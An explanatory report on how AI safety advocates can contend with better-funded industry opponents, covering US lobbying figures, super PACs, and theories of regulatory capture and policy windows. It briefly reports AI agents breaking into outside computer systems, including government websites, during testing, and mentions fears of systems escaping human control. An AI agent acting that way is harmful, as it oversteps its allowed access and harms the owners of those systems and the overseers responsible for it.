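# How AI safety advocates can act when better-funded opponents resist safety rules

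## Who is fighting over AI safety rules, and with what means

AI safety rules are laws and regulations that require developers of advanced artificial intelligence to look for dangers in their systems, report them, or keep them within limits. Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. The harms people fear range from cyberattacks and help with biological weapons to systems that escape human control. Safety advocates are the groups, experts, officials and companies that press for binding rules on these risks. Industry opponents are the companies, investors and trade groups that work to block, weaken, delay or override such rules. Some AI companies are not opponents, and a few have funded safety advocates.

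US states have moved first on AI rules, while Congress has passed no comprehensive law. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI measures in 2025, according to *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026), and California and New York were among the states that passed laws requiring more openness from large AI companies. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Later that month, the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with President Trump. Advocates want legal duties because a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive.

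### The rules in dispute

The lightest proposals deal with disclosure. Some would require developers to publish safety plans explaining how they test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, and what they will do if a test turns out badly. Others would require developers to report incidents to a government office within a set number of days, for example when an AI agent breaks into an outside computer system during a test. Lau and colleagues noted that AI companies disclosed new break-ins of this sort in September 2026, some of them into government websites.

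In an outside audit, an independent firm examines the model and the company's records, much as an accountant goes through a bank's books. Whistleblower protection bars a company from firing an employee who tells officials about a danger it has kept quiet. Liability lets victims sue the developer for damages, as a hospital could if an AI-written virus disabled its computers.

The most far-reaching power would let an official keep a model off the market until it passed a test, as drug regulators do with medicines. The federal government has come close to this without a safety statute. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in June 2026, and that the company's models went offline while it negotiated.

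Much of the fighting is about who may make these rules. Industry opponents have asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, which means passing a federal law that overrides or forbids them. Congress rejected pre-emption twice in 2025, according to the tracking site Legis1.

### The two camps and the companies between them

The best-known opponent is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and it works with an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* traced several of the people who run these bodies to one Republican consulting firm, Targeted Victory, and to the cryptocurrency industry's earlier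 campaign in Washington. Among established lobbies, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, had 91 lobbyists on AI issues in 2025, the most of any organisation in the count Moore reported. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group hostile to the large technology companies, lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft as supporters of blanket pre-emption in *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists*, though the companies' own stated positions are often more qualified.

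The advocates are a more varied group. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI Action work mainly on AI, while Public Citizen is an older watchdog with many other causes. In April, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) joined with parents, children's safety campaigners, environmental groups and AI safety groups to call on members of Congress to disavow support from AI super PACs. These allies do not all want the same thing, and a parent who wants limits on chatbots for teenagers may have no opinion on audits of frontier models. Public First Action, a bipartisan non-profit led by former congressman Brad Carson, runs the advocates' election work.

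Anthropic falls between the camps. It sells frontier models but also gave $20 million to Public First Action, which may use the money to educate the public about AI policy but not for political purposes. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow development. OpenAI is harder to place because it joined the pledge to slow down and paused training of its most capable models, while its president remained a major donor to Leading the Future.

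Support from a large company also raises the suspicion that the rules serve its own interests. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, called big business "the father of the regulations". Regulatory capture means steering regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, and Carney's view is that an industry doesn't need to capture rules it created. The suspicion has a sound economic basis, since a rich company can absorb costs that would put a smaller rival out of business. This does not show that a given rule is bad, but it is a reason to read Anthropic's proposals as closely as Meta's.

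CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that both election groups accept some guardrails. Leading the Future supported the final version of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, after the governor had secured weaker reporting duties and smaller penalties. Carson told CNBC that pre-emption would be natural if Congress produced a comprehensive federal approach. But an adviser at the progressive group Demand Progress told the columnist Ryan Cooper that Leading the Future favours a national framework in general and opposes every component anyone proposes for it. The RAISE Act is only a partial counterexample, because the group came to support it after it had been weakened.

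### The case against the rules

Opponents most often complain that state AI laws form a patchwork. A developer offers the same model in every state, so fifty legislatures with fifty definitions of an "incident" could produce a lot of paperwork without making anyone safer, and the strictest state would in effect set policy for the whole country. Leading the Future's two directors, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, have warned that a "patchwork of regulation" would slow the use of AI and cost American jobs. The complaint has substance, since 38 states enacted AI laws in 2025 by Legis1's count. Its weak point is the lack of a federal replacement for those laws. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who works on AI policy, told CNBC that members of both parties object to "preempting with nothing".

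Another argument against safety rules is that they burden small firms most. A compliance report takes about as much legal work at a company of ten people as at one of ten thousand, so a uniform requirement may protect the large companies it was meant to restrain. Legislators can address this by exempting small developers, and the transparency laws in California and New York apply to large companies. But a badly drawn threshold can cover a university laboratory or miss a small firm with a dangerous model.

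Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Moffatt and Vlasto also present light regulation as crucial to economic security and the race against China. On this view, delay at home gives both the market and the military advantage to China, which will not wait. The strength of this argument depends on the rule. A duty to publish a safety plan takes up days of a large developer's staff time, whereas a power to block a release could delay it by months.

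The two sides also disagree about how much proof legislators should demand before acting against a harm that might be impossible to undo. No frontier model has caused a catastrophe, and legislators who write rules against a harm that nobody has observed may aim at the wrong thing and lock the mistake into law. Some advocates accept part of this argument. The Center for AI Policy's *AI’s Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* conceded that people do not yet widely know or understand the harms, and that industry experts can help keep rules from covering the wrong kinds of software. It still supported rules, arguing that the harms could be very severe and that safety work was not keeping pace. The break-ins of 2026 have strengthened the evidence, but they happened in testing and fell far short of the disasters that advocates fear most.

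### How money becomes influence

A US bill becomes law when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text, usually after committee work, and the president signs it or two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. A federal agency makes a rule using power that an earlier law gave it. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, and issues a final text that opponents can challenge in court. Both sides can apply pressure at each of these steps.

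Inside lobbying is direct contact with lawmakers and officials, usually out of public view. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Axios. Much of what lobbyists offer is information. Congressional aides cover many subjects and have little time for each, so whoever explains the technology to them also chooses which parts to explain. Moore noted that academics have said AI lobbyists gain an edge over impartial policy groups by presenting their visits as education.

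Outside lobbying puts pressure on officials through the public, the press, protest or advertising. The industry's 2025 advertising campaigns cost millions of dollars. Advocates' open letters and joint press releases are also outside lobbying, but they cost far less. Election spending affects a politician's chances of winning office. A super PAC can help elect a friend or punish a critic, and other legislators notice when a critic is punished.

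Funding research takes longer to influence policy. When a company pays a think tank to estimate the cost of a bill, its allies in Congress can cite the think tank, which sounds more neutral than the company. Donors who care about AI risk similarly fund studies of dangerous capabilities, and they have spent far more on research than on lobbying.

AI companies and safety advocates both hire former officials, who bring contacts and knowledge of procedure. OpenAI hired Norm Coleman, a former member of Congress, as it expanded its lobbying in 2024. One group that lobbies on the risks of "uncontrolled superintelligence" had seven lobbyists, all of whom had worked in Congress, two of them as congressmen (*Lobbying Report*, second quarter 2026, signed by Jeffrey H. Starr).

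Lawsuits can bypass the legislature. A company can ask a judge to strike down a state law or suspend an agency's rule, and even a case it loses may delay enforcement. Advocates and state governments sue too. Lau and colleagues reported that in September 2026 Florida was seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

### Lobbying totals in 2025 and 2026

Federal law requires lobbyists to report their spending every quarter. Watchdogs and news organisations add up the filings, and their totals differ. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counted $41.8 million in lobbying by 11 large technology and AI companies and their main trade associations in the first half of 2026, about 10 percent more than a year earlier. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the combined spending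 of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 percent more than in the same quarter of 2025. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in that quarter, the most of any large technology company.

| Organisation | Period | Reported federal lobbying | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
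| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Alphabet (Google) | April–June 2026 | $5.3 million | Issue One |
| Microsoft | April–June 2026 | about $3 million | Issue One |
| Anthropic | April–June 2026 | $1.97 million | Issue One |
| Nvidia | April–June 2026 | $1.25 million | Issue One |
| OpenAI | April–June 2026 | $1.2 million | Issue One |
| Amazon | all of 2025 | $17.89 million | *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* |
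| Americans for Responsible Innovation | from April 2024 into 2026 | $2.81 million | Legis1 |
| Center for AI Policy | December 2023–March 2025 | $483,720 | Legis1 |

Americans for Responsible Innovation spent less than half as much in roughly two years as Meta spent in three months. Industry also has more lobbyists. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* searched House disclosure records for mentions of AI and closely related subjects, and found more than 3,500 lobbyists who had worked on them in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Of the 100 organisations that hired the most, 91 were companies or corporate trade groups.

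These figures are rough. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios reported $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One reported $5.3 million for its parent company. POGO's numbers are higher than either, probably because the three groups count subsidiaries and hired lobbying firms differently. On the standard form, used for the Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026), a filer enters a single estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000, for all its lobbying in the quarter. The filer lists subjects and bills but does not divide the money among them or state which side it took. Meta's second-quarter total therefore covers privacy, online child safety and energy as well as AI, and Anthropic's lobbying for safety standards cannot be distinguished on the form from another company's lobbying against them. The form covers only contact with Congress and federal agencies, so it excludes work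 in state capitals, advertising, election spending and grants to think tanks.

Advocates' funding could be thin, as it was for the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that wanted Congress to license the most powerful models. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides in about two years, but it ran out of money and closed in 2025. This was partly due to its own mistakes: it had hired too fast, and two of its founding team left early. It also depended on a few donors who had strict standards for funding political work. All the lobbying spending it reported up to March 2025 would have covered little more than a week of Meta's lobbying in 2026.

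The funding gap is widest in lobbying and narrower in elections. By the end of June 2026, Public First Action had spent $20 million on the advocates' side, against a little over $24 million for Leading the Future, according to CNBC. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong about elections when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Some of the advocates' money is hard to trace because Public First Action does not publish its donors' names. The public knows of Anthropic's $20 million because Anthropic announced it.

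## Theory: why the better-funded side usually wins, and when it loses

The gap in lobbying money between AI companies and safety advocates fits a pattern described by the economist Mancur Olson in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that people in a large group usually won't act together to advance a shared interest, even if all of them are rational and agree on the goal. Most scholars at the time assumed that they would. But each member gets the benefit whether or not he helped to win it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Economists call this free riding.

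### Small groups with large stakes

Suppose a rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and reduce risk by an amount worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The companies would lose $1 billion and the public would gain $3 billion, a net gain of $2 billion for the country. Suppose also that a lobbying campaign costs $20 million and shifts the chance of passage by 25 percentage points in favor of whichever side runs it.

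Raising the chance of avoiding a $200 million cost by 25 percentage points is worth $50 million to one company. That company could pay for the whole $20 million campaign and still expect to gain $30 million, even if the other four gave nothing. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain from paying the whole cost. If the campaign cost $100 million, no company would pay for it alone. But the five could put in $20 million each for an expected benefit of $50 million each, and in a group that small everyone would notice who had not paid.

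The public appears to get an even better return. A $20 million campaign would cost about seven cents a person and bring each person an expected $2.50. But one person's seven cents changes the chance of passage so little that it returns less than a millionth of a cent to that person. If everyone else pays, he gets the $2.50 anyway. Olson called such a group "latent" because it has power that its members have no private reason to use.

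Large groups do organise when they can offer members benefits that outsiders cannot get, or can compel them to pay. The American Medical Association published scientific journals, and many unions made membership a condition of the job. AI safety groups have few such benefits to offer and depend on donors. Olson thought his theory was not particularly useful for philanthropic bodies. A single rich donor who cares enough can fund the public's side, just as a single company can fund the industry's, but the group may close if the donor loses interest.

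Olson also argued that business power has limits. An industry with only a few firms is strong on issues specific to it, such as a tariff or a tax loophole. But business as a whole is a large group, so it has free riders too. About 5 percent of the National Association of Manufacturers' members gave about half its money, and the association still failed to stop social-welfare laws and progressive taxes. On issues that divide the nation, business also faces organised labour and other large groups. A duty to report incidents concerns a handful of AI developers and few other people, so Olson's logic favours the developers there, but less so in a dispute about jobs or children.

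### Capture and the proof of it

Olson explained why companies are good at resisting rules, but the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that they often want them. A government can give an industry benefits it cannot provide for itself, by paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. Stigler thought established firms would usually rather have barriers against newcomers than cash, since newcomers would come to claim a share of the cash. US limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in subsidies. The federal board that licensed airlines had not allowed a single new long-distance carrier since 1938. Stigler concluded that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

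In his account, political parties need votes and money, and an industry can supply both. Voters have little reason to study a policy that costs each of them a few dollars. A legislator who turns down requests from ten industries gives each industry a reason to fund a rival at the next election, while most of the voters whose money he saved never hear of it.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. He compared the weight limits that 48 states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Consistent with his theory, the limits were tighter where railways carried freight over short distances, and so competed directly with trucks, and looser where farmers owned many trucks. He also tested whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws earlier, but admitted that those results were "not robust". A fiftieth-anniversary appraisal in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's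 article.

The larger trouble is with inferring a rule's purpose from its effects. Almost any rule leaves someone better off, so a scholar who looks for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, compared this to a murder inquiry in which the victim's son had quarrelled with him. The quarrel makes the son a suspect, but no court should convict him on it. To prove capture, in their view, a critic has to do three things:

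- say what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could contradict;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry meant this to happen and did something that plausibly helped to cause it.

In the book's chapter on *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter points out that a policy can match an industry's wishes without capture, because the public may want the same thing. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the rule still does more good than having no rule, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. They add a form that Stigler paid little attention to, "corrosive capture", in which an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced. Their possible examples include federal bank regulators' use of pre-emption to override state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s.

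This standard makes capture hard for anyone in the AI dispute to prove. Anthropic's support for a safety law does not prove that the law is captured. Leading the Future's support for pre-emption does not prove corrosive capture either, unless a critic can also show that the state laws served the public, which those who make the patchwork argument deny. Carpenter and Moss note that activists could capture a regulator too, if they valued safety more than the public does and skewed the rules to match.

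### How the weaker side can win

Industries do lose some fights. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider explained this by who joins in. When two unequal sides fight in private, the stronger one wins, so the weaker side has a reason to bring in bystanders and the stronger side to keep them out. *Gaining Government Allies* (Baumgartner and Mahoney, 2002) contrasts this view with Olson's and Stigler's. Politicians worry about the next election as well as the economy, and competition between political parties gives one of them a motive to take up the weaker side's cause. Schattschneider thought this could happen, but not that it always did.

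Widening a conflict has drawbacks. New allies bring their own demands, so an advocate who wanted audits of frontier models may end up campaigning about data centres. The other side also gains recruits. Baumgartner and Mahoney cite Mark Smith's research on the US Chamber of Commerce, whose big campaigns attract powerful allies in government but also a large and determined opposition.

Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, explained more exactly what changes when the bystanders get involved. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters followed the subject, and organised managers generally got the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributes this to low salience, meaning that the public pays little attention to an issue. When salience is low, legislators defer to managers' knowledge of business,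 and managers sit on the committees that draft the details. When salience rises, politicians who defer to managers risk losing votes, and the managers' expertise counts for less. Executive pay, for example, angered voters, and managers had more trouble controlling the rules on it.

Much of AI regulation is quiet politics in this sense. Few voters will have a view on how many days a developer should have to report an incident, or how much computing power should bring a model under a law. Even if public anger forces a bill through, officials and company lawyers may settle those details a year later, when the press has stopped covering it. Culpepper's theory therefore gives advocates a reason both to seek public attention and to keep some experts involved after it fades.

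A small lobby can also matter without a large following. David Austen-Smith and John Wright, in *Counteractive Lobbying* (1994), treated lobbying as the supply of information to a legislator who isn't sure which vote would serve him best. A group with no opponent can exaggerate, but this becomes risky when a rival may lobby the same legislator, so the legislator learns more. Groups also lobby legislators who already agree with them, which would look like a waste of money if they weren't trying to counter what the other side has said. Austen-Smith and Wright found this pattern in the lobbying over Robert Bork's failed nomination to the Supreme Court in 1987.

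Suppose a trade group tells a senator that an audit bill would bankrupt start-ups. One advocate who shows the senator the clause exempting small companies can undo much of the visit's effect, and the trade group gains little by sending nine more people to repeat the claim. On this view, advocates need only enough money to be present, which is far less than they would need to match their opponents. But the model covers only the effect of information, not a donor's threat to spend $10 million on a senator's challenger.

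John Kingdon studied the timing of policy change in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), for which he interviewed officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on US health and transport policy. He concluded that problems, proposals and the political mood develop more or less separately. Officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a focusing event (a sudden and visible harm). Specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years before anyone asks for them. The political mood shifts with elections, changes of personnel and public opinion. When a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable mood come together, a policy window opens, and a proposal that had no chance before can pass. Windows close quickly, sometimes because nobody had a proposal ready.

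Kingdon compared people who push policy proposals to surfers waiting for a big wave. They can't make the wave, but they have to be ready to ride it when it comes. For an AI safety group, being ready means drafting the bill, finding sponsors and answering technical objections before an accident makes Congress want a bill.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some of the allies who join a campaign hope to make money from it. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), named after two groups that supported laws in the American South banning alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists publicly supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because they closed legal competitors for a day. A politician could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists. Yandle thought lasting regulation often has both kinds of support.

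In AI policy, safety groups are the Baptists and a large developer is the bootlegger. If an audit costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of its revenue on it, while a company with $10 million spends half. The large company might welcome the rule because it burdens smaller competitors more. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on Olson and Stigler to argue that the largest technology companies are the best-organised group in any fight over technology law, so they are likely to shape the rules meant for them. He prefers general laws about negligence, fraud and contract, which courts can apply to any technology. He thinks early statutes force legislators to guess how a technology will develop, and agencies then struggle to update the rules.

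A rule can also do good while protecting incumbents. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is so expensive that large firms can afford it far more easily than small ones, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to leave the business.

Legislators can partly answer the objection by exempting small developers and making duties rise with a model's abilities. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) also suggests free compliance software, supervised trials for start-ups and grants for university and non-profit developers. The fight over SB 1047 is further evidence against the objection. This 2024 California bill would have put documentation and review duties on the largest AI companies for a narrow class of advanced models. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting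 Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, large parts of the technology industry fought it as hard as they could. Companies that expected a law to shut out their rivals would have had little reason to oppose it.

This answers the claim that AI safety bills are mainly a plot by incumbents, but the worry remains because companies can come to like a rule they once fought. Carpenter and Moss discuss the limits on cotton dust in American textile mills, where the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had paid to comply. Viscusi thought they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could also explain why the firms stopped asking.

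It also matters which companies the safety rules cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator, a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts the product for a particular use. In the model, weak safety standards on the specialist alone could make the final product less safe, while well-chosen standards on both firms improved safety and performance. This result comes from a mathematical model, not from a real market, but it gives legislators a reason to be cautious when a large developer proposes regulating only the "uses" of AI, because that rule would fall on the developer's customers.

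A company can play the Baptist's part itself. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety work can steer governments away from binding law. Their main example is testing models for dangerous abilities. Companies present the tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will add that safeguard", but describe the science behind them as too young to support legislation. More research then makes the voluntary system look more respectable and legislation seem less urgent. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive wrote of SB 1047 that the science being so new was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar argument to the US government in 2023.

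The argument is a useful warning, but it does not prove capture. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests don't work, and their quotations show what companies asked for, not why they built the tests. The science was young, and a threshold that legislators set in 2023 might well have become outdated. A practical way to identify capture is to ask whether a company offers its tests as a way to meet a legal duty or as a reason not to have one.

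### Whether to wait for an opening

Kingdon's advice depends on later windows being about as useful as earlier ones. Barnett (2026) doubts this for AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to frontier development, and his paper *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they wanted to. One is the growing influence of AI companies, which will become richer and may use their own systems to persuade the public. Their leaders believe in the technology and stand to gain enormously from it. Barnett expects this influence to be stronger if society comes to depend on AI, and to increase public support for the technology.

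How urgently advocates should act because of this depends on the odds. Suppose a bill has a 5 percent chance of passing in an ordinary year and a 50 percent chance just after a serious accident, and that there is a 50 percent chance of such an accident in the next five years. Waiting for an accident then gives the bill a 25 percent chance of passing. Company influence would have to cut the bill's chance after an accident from 50 percent to 10 percent before waiting was no better than acting now. That would be a large drop in five years, and Barnett himself classifies company influence as reversible.

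His better argument for acting quickly is technical. He rates the public release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody could be sure of deleting every copy. He says the same of research that lets developers train such models with ever fewer chips. Nobody knows where the point of no return lies. If the accident that creates the chance to pass a law is itself the release of such a model, the law will come too late to serve its purpose.

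The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In Kingdon's account, advocates prepare while they wait for a policy window, and much of what Barnett wants now is preparation, such as tracking AI chips, reporting on models' abilities and protecting whistleblowers. These measures cost companies little compared with a halt, so they may need a smaller window. A failed attempt can still use up money and allies' patience, and an early law can give officials powers they misuse. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which supports strong oversight, warns that a regulator could punish laboratories that had fallen out of political favour.

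### Four predictions

If Olson and Stigler are right, the side with more money should usually win, and most reliably on narrow questions that affect a few firms. Under Austen-Smith and Wright's model, that advantage should shrink once both sides have lobbyists. Evidence from many fights that spending had little relation to success would count against the simple version of the theory.

Culpepper's theory predicts that industry will win less often as public attention grows. Industry should recover some of its losses when attention falls and officials write the details. The theory would be wrong if companies did just as well on widely covered issues as on obscure ones.

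Schattschneider's and Yandle's arguments imply that a diverse coalition, meaning an alliance of groups that usually differ in interests or party, should achieve more than an equally rich alliance of similar groups. The gain should be smaller when the partners' demands for the bill conflict.

Kingdon's account implies that a proposal will do better soon after a focusing event than before it, and best if someone drafted it in advance. Barnett's implies that binding limits on AI companies should become harder to pass each year if public concern stays the same.

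## Studies of documents and news: how companies resist regulation

Theories of lobbying help predict which side will win, but advocates also need to know which tactics companies use so they can choose a fitting response. For example, a good fact sheet may rebut a lobbyist's claim about a bill, but it won't help when a company keeps its own safety findings secret. Researchers have tried to catalogue these tactics using news reports, interviews, public comments and scientific papers.

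### Twenty-seven tactics in 100 news articles

The fullest catalogue for AI comes from Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news about AI regulation, and compared it with earlier work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries. They sorted what they found into 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories:

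- **Direct influence on policy:** lobbying, private meetings, political donations and economic threats against governments.
- **Conflicting involvement:** officials who move between government and industry (the "revolving door"), companies that help to write rules without a legal mandate, and officials who own part of a company they oversee.
- **Market influence:** technical standards set by industry groups or a dominant firm, small firms recruited to oppose a rule, and threats against competitors.
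- **Elusion of law:** ignoring or misreading existing laws, moving work to places with weaker rules, bribery, and retaliation against whistleblowers and authorities.
- **Influence on knowledge and debate:** ten mechanisms, among them research funding, event sponsorship, publicity campaigns, playing down risks, and governments' adoption of industry arguments.

The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles. It drew 25 at random from articles its members had collected on regulation and capture. To choose the other 75, it searched for news around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final talks on the European Union's AI Act, narrowed more than 24,000 results to 181 relevant Reuters articles, and took a sample.

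Two people coded each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then reviewed every disagreement and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. This left 249 instances, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

Influence on debate was the most frequent category, followed by elusion of law, which mostly meant that companies disregarded competition, privacy, copyright or labour laws or interpreted them contentiously. In 49 articles, the coders also found an argument that they thought served to justify capture. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest, such as the AI race, came next, followed by arguments about competitiveness in 12. Complaints about unclear or fragmented rules, which resemble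 the American patchwork argument, appeared in only 7.

These frequencies depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' own pool but in 3 percent of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. Lobbying is surely more common than the Reuters figure suggests, since private meetings rarely make the news, unlike lawsuits and fines. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their data cannot show whether any mechanism changed a rule.

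The definitions also do little to exclude innocent conduct. "Playing victim" covers industry complaints about unfair rules, even justified ones, and the definitions would count Anthropic's lobbying for safety standards too. By Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, the 249 instances are at most evidence that companies tried to gain influence. The researchers openly call capture an emergency and want to help people resist it.

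Birhane and colleagues draw their proposed counter-measures mostly from older campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries. They take two measures from tobacco control: binding rules on contact between officials and companies, and protection of academic research from industry influence. Their example from the drug industry is a 2021 campaign that pressed the US government to change its position on waiving some international patent rules for Covid-19 products. For oil, they cite a review by Thomas-Walters and colleagues, which found strong evidence that climate activism can shift public opinion and press coverage, and moderate evidence that it can affect voting and how politicians communicate. The review is better evidence than the drug campaign, because we can't tell from a single success whether the campaign caused it. Birhane and colleagues concede that efforts against all three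 industries have often fallen short.

Interviews can reveal some of what the press misses. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts which outcomes would amount to capture of US AI policy and how companies exert influence. The channels the experts identified included setting the agenda, funding academics, managing the information that officials receive, shaping press coverage, and winning deference through status. Wei and colleagues regard industry participation as an important part of policymaking, not as capture in itself. The interviews predate the industry's AI super PACs. Seventeen opinions cannot show how often each channel works, but they suggest that control of information matters as much as money.

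### Evidence in public comments

In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called one version of this worry "information capture", in which an industry can send an agency so much technical material that only the industry's own experts can keep up with it. If AI companies did this in public, their comments to agencies should contain more evidence than anyone else's.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) compared how many sources different types of commenter cite. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets on AI, a docket being the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. They removed comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used AI models to help extract every source that each comment cited, and held comment length constant in the comparison. In the table, businesses are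 the baseline, so a figure of 2 means twice as many citations as a business comment of equal length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade groups and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

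*The difference from business could be due to chance.

Businesses cited websites far more than research or law. Their trade groups cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate. Tran and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour in which firms describe their experience and trade groups make the legal arguments.

This finding complicates the claim that industry floods regulators with information, at least in public comments, but does not refute it, because citations are only one kind of information. A company's most valuable knowledge may be an engineer's account of how a model behaves, written without citations. The researchers also left out reports attached to comments, and companies can speak to officials privately.

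Commenters who cite many sources are not necessarily neutral. More than half of the 779 commenters in one part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. Tran and colleagues call civil society commenters "honest brokers" because they drew on many kinds of source, but the data do not include which policies a comment supported, and a group could cite many sources that all favour the same position.

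A group with little money can still afford to comment on a proposed rule. Commenting takes staff time but no lobbyist's fee, and the agency has to consider the comments. Research reviewed by Tran and colleagues suggests which comments are most useful. In a survey by Topazian and colleagues, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Balla and colleagues found that mass comment campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules. One well-documented comment with proposed wording is therefore probably more useful than ten thousand form letters, and the trade groups' example suggests having a lawyer help write it.

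Advocates shouldn't expect too much from commenting on proposed rules. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to comments, but that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love thinks agencies often acknowledge comments to protect their rules in court.

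### Company money in research

Citing research helps advocates less if companies have shaped it. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, explain how this can happen without fraud. A company can publish its favourable findings and withhold the rest. It can fund scientists whose methods or topics already suit it, without interfering in their work. It can also refuse to give other researchers data. X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month.

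A company's choice of statistical methods can also affect what its research reports. In a study of the 2020 US election that Meta ran with academics, people who left its platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6 percent less. The result passed the usual statistical test but failed after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, so the team reported no significant effect. It would have passed the looser threshold used in an earlier Meta study of the platform's benefits for well-being. The correction was good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta's researchers applied a stricter standard to possible harms than to benefits.

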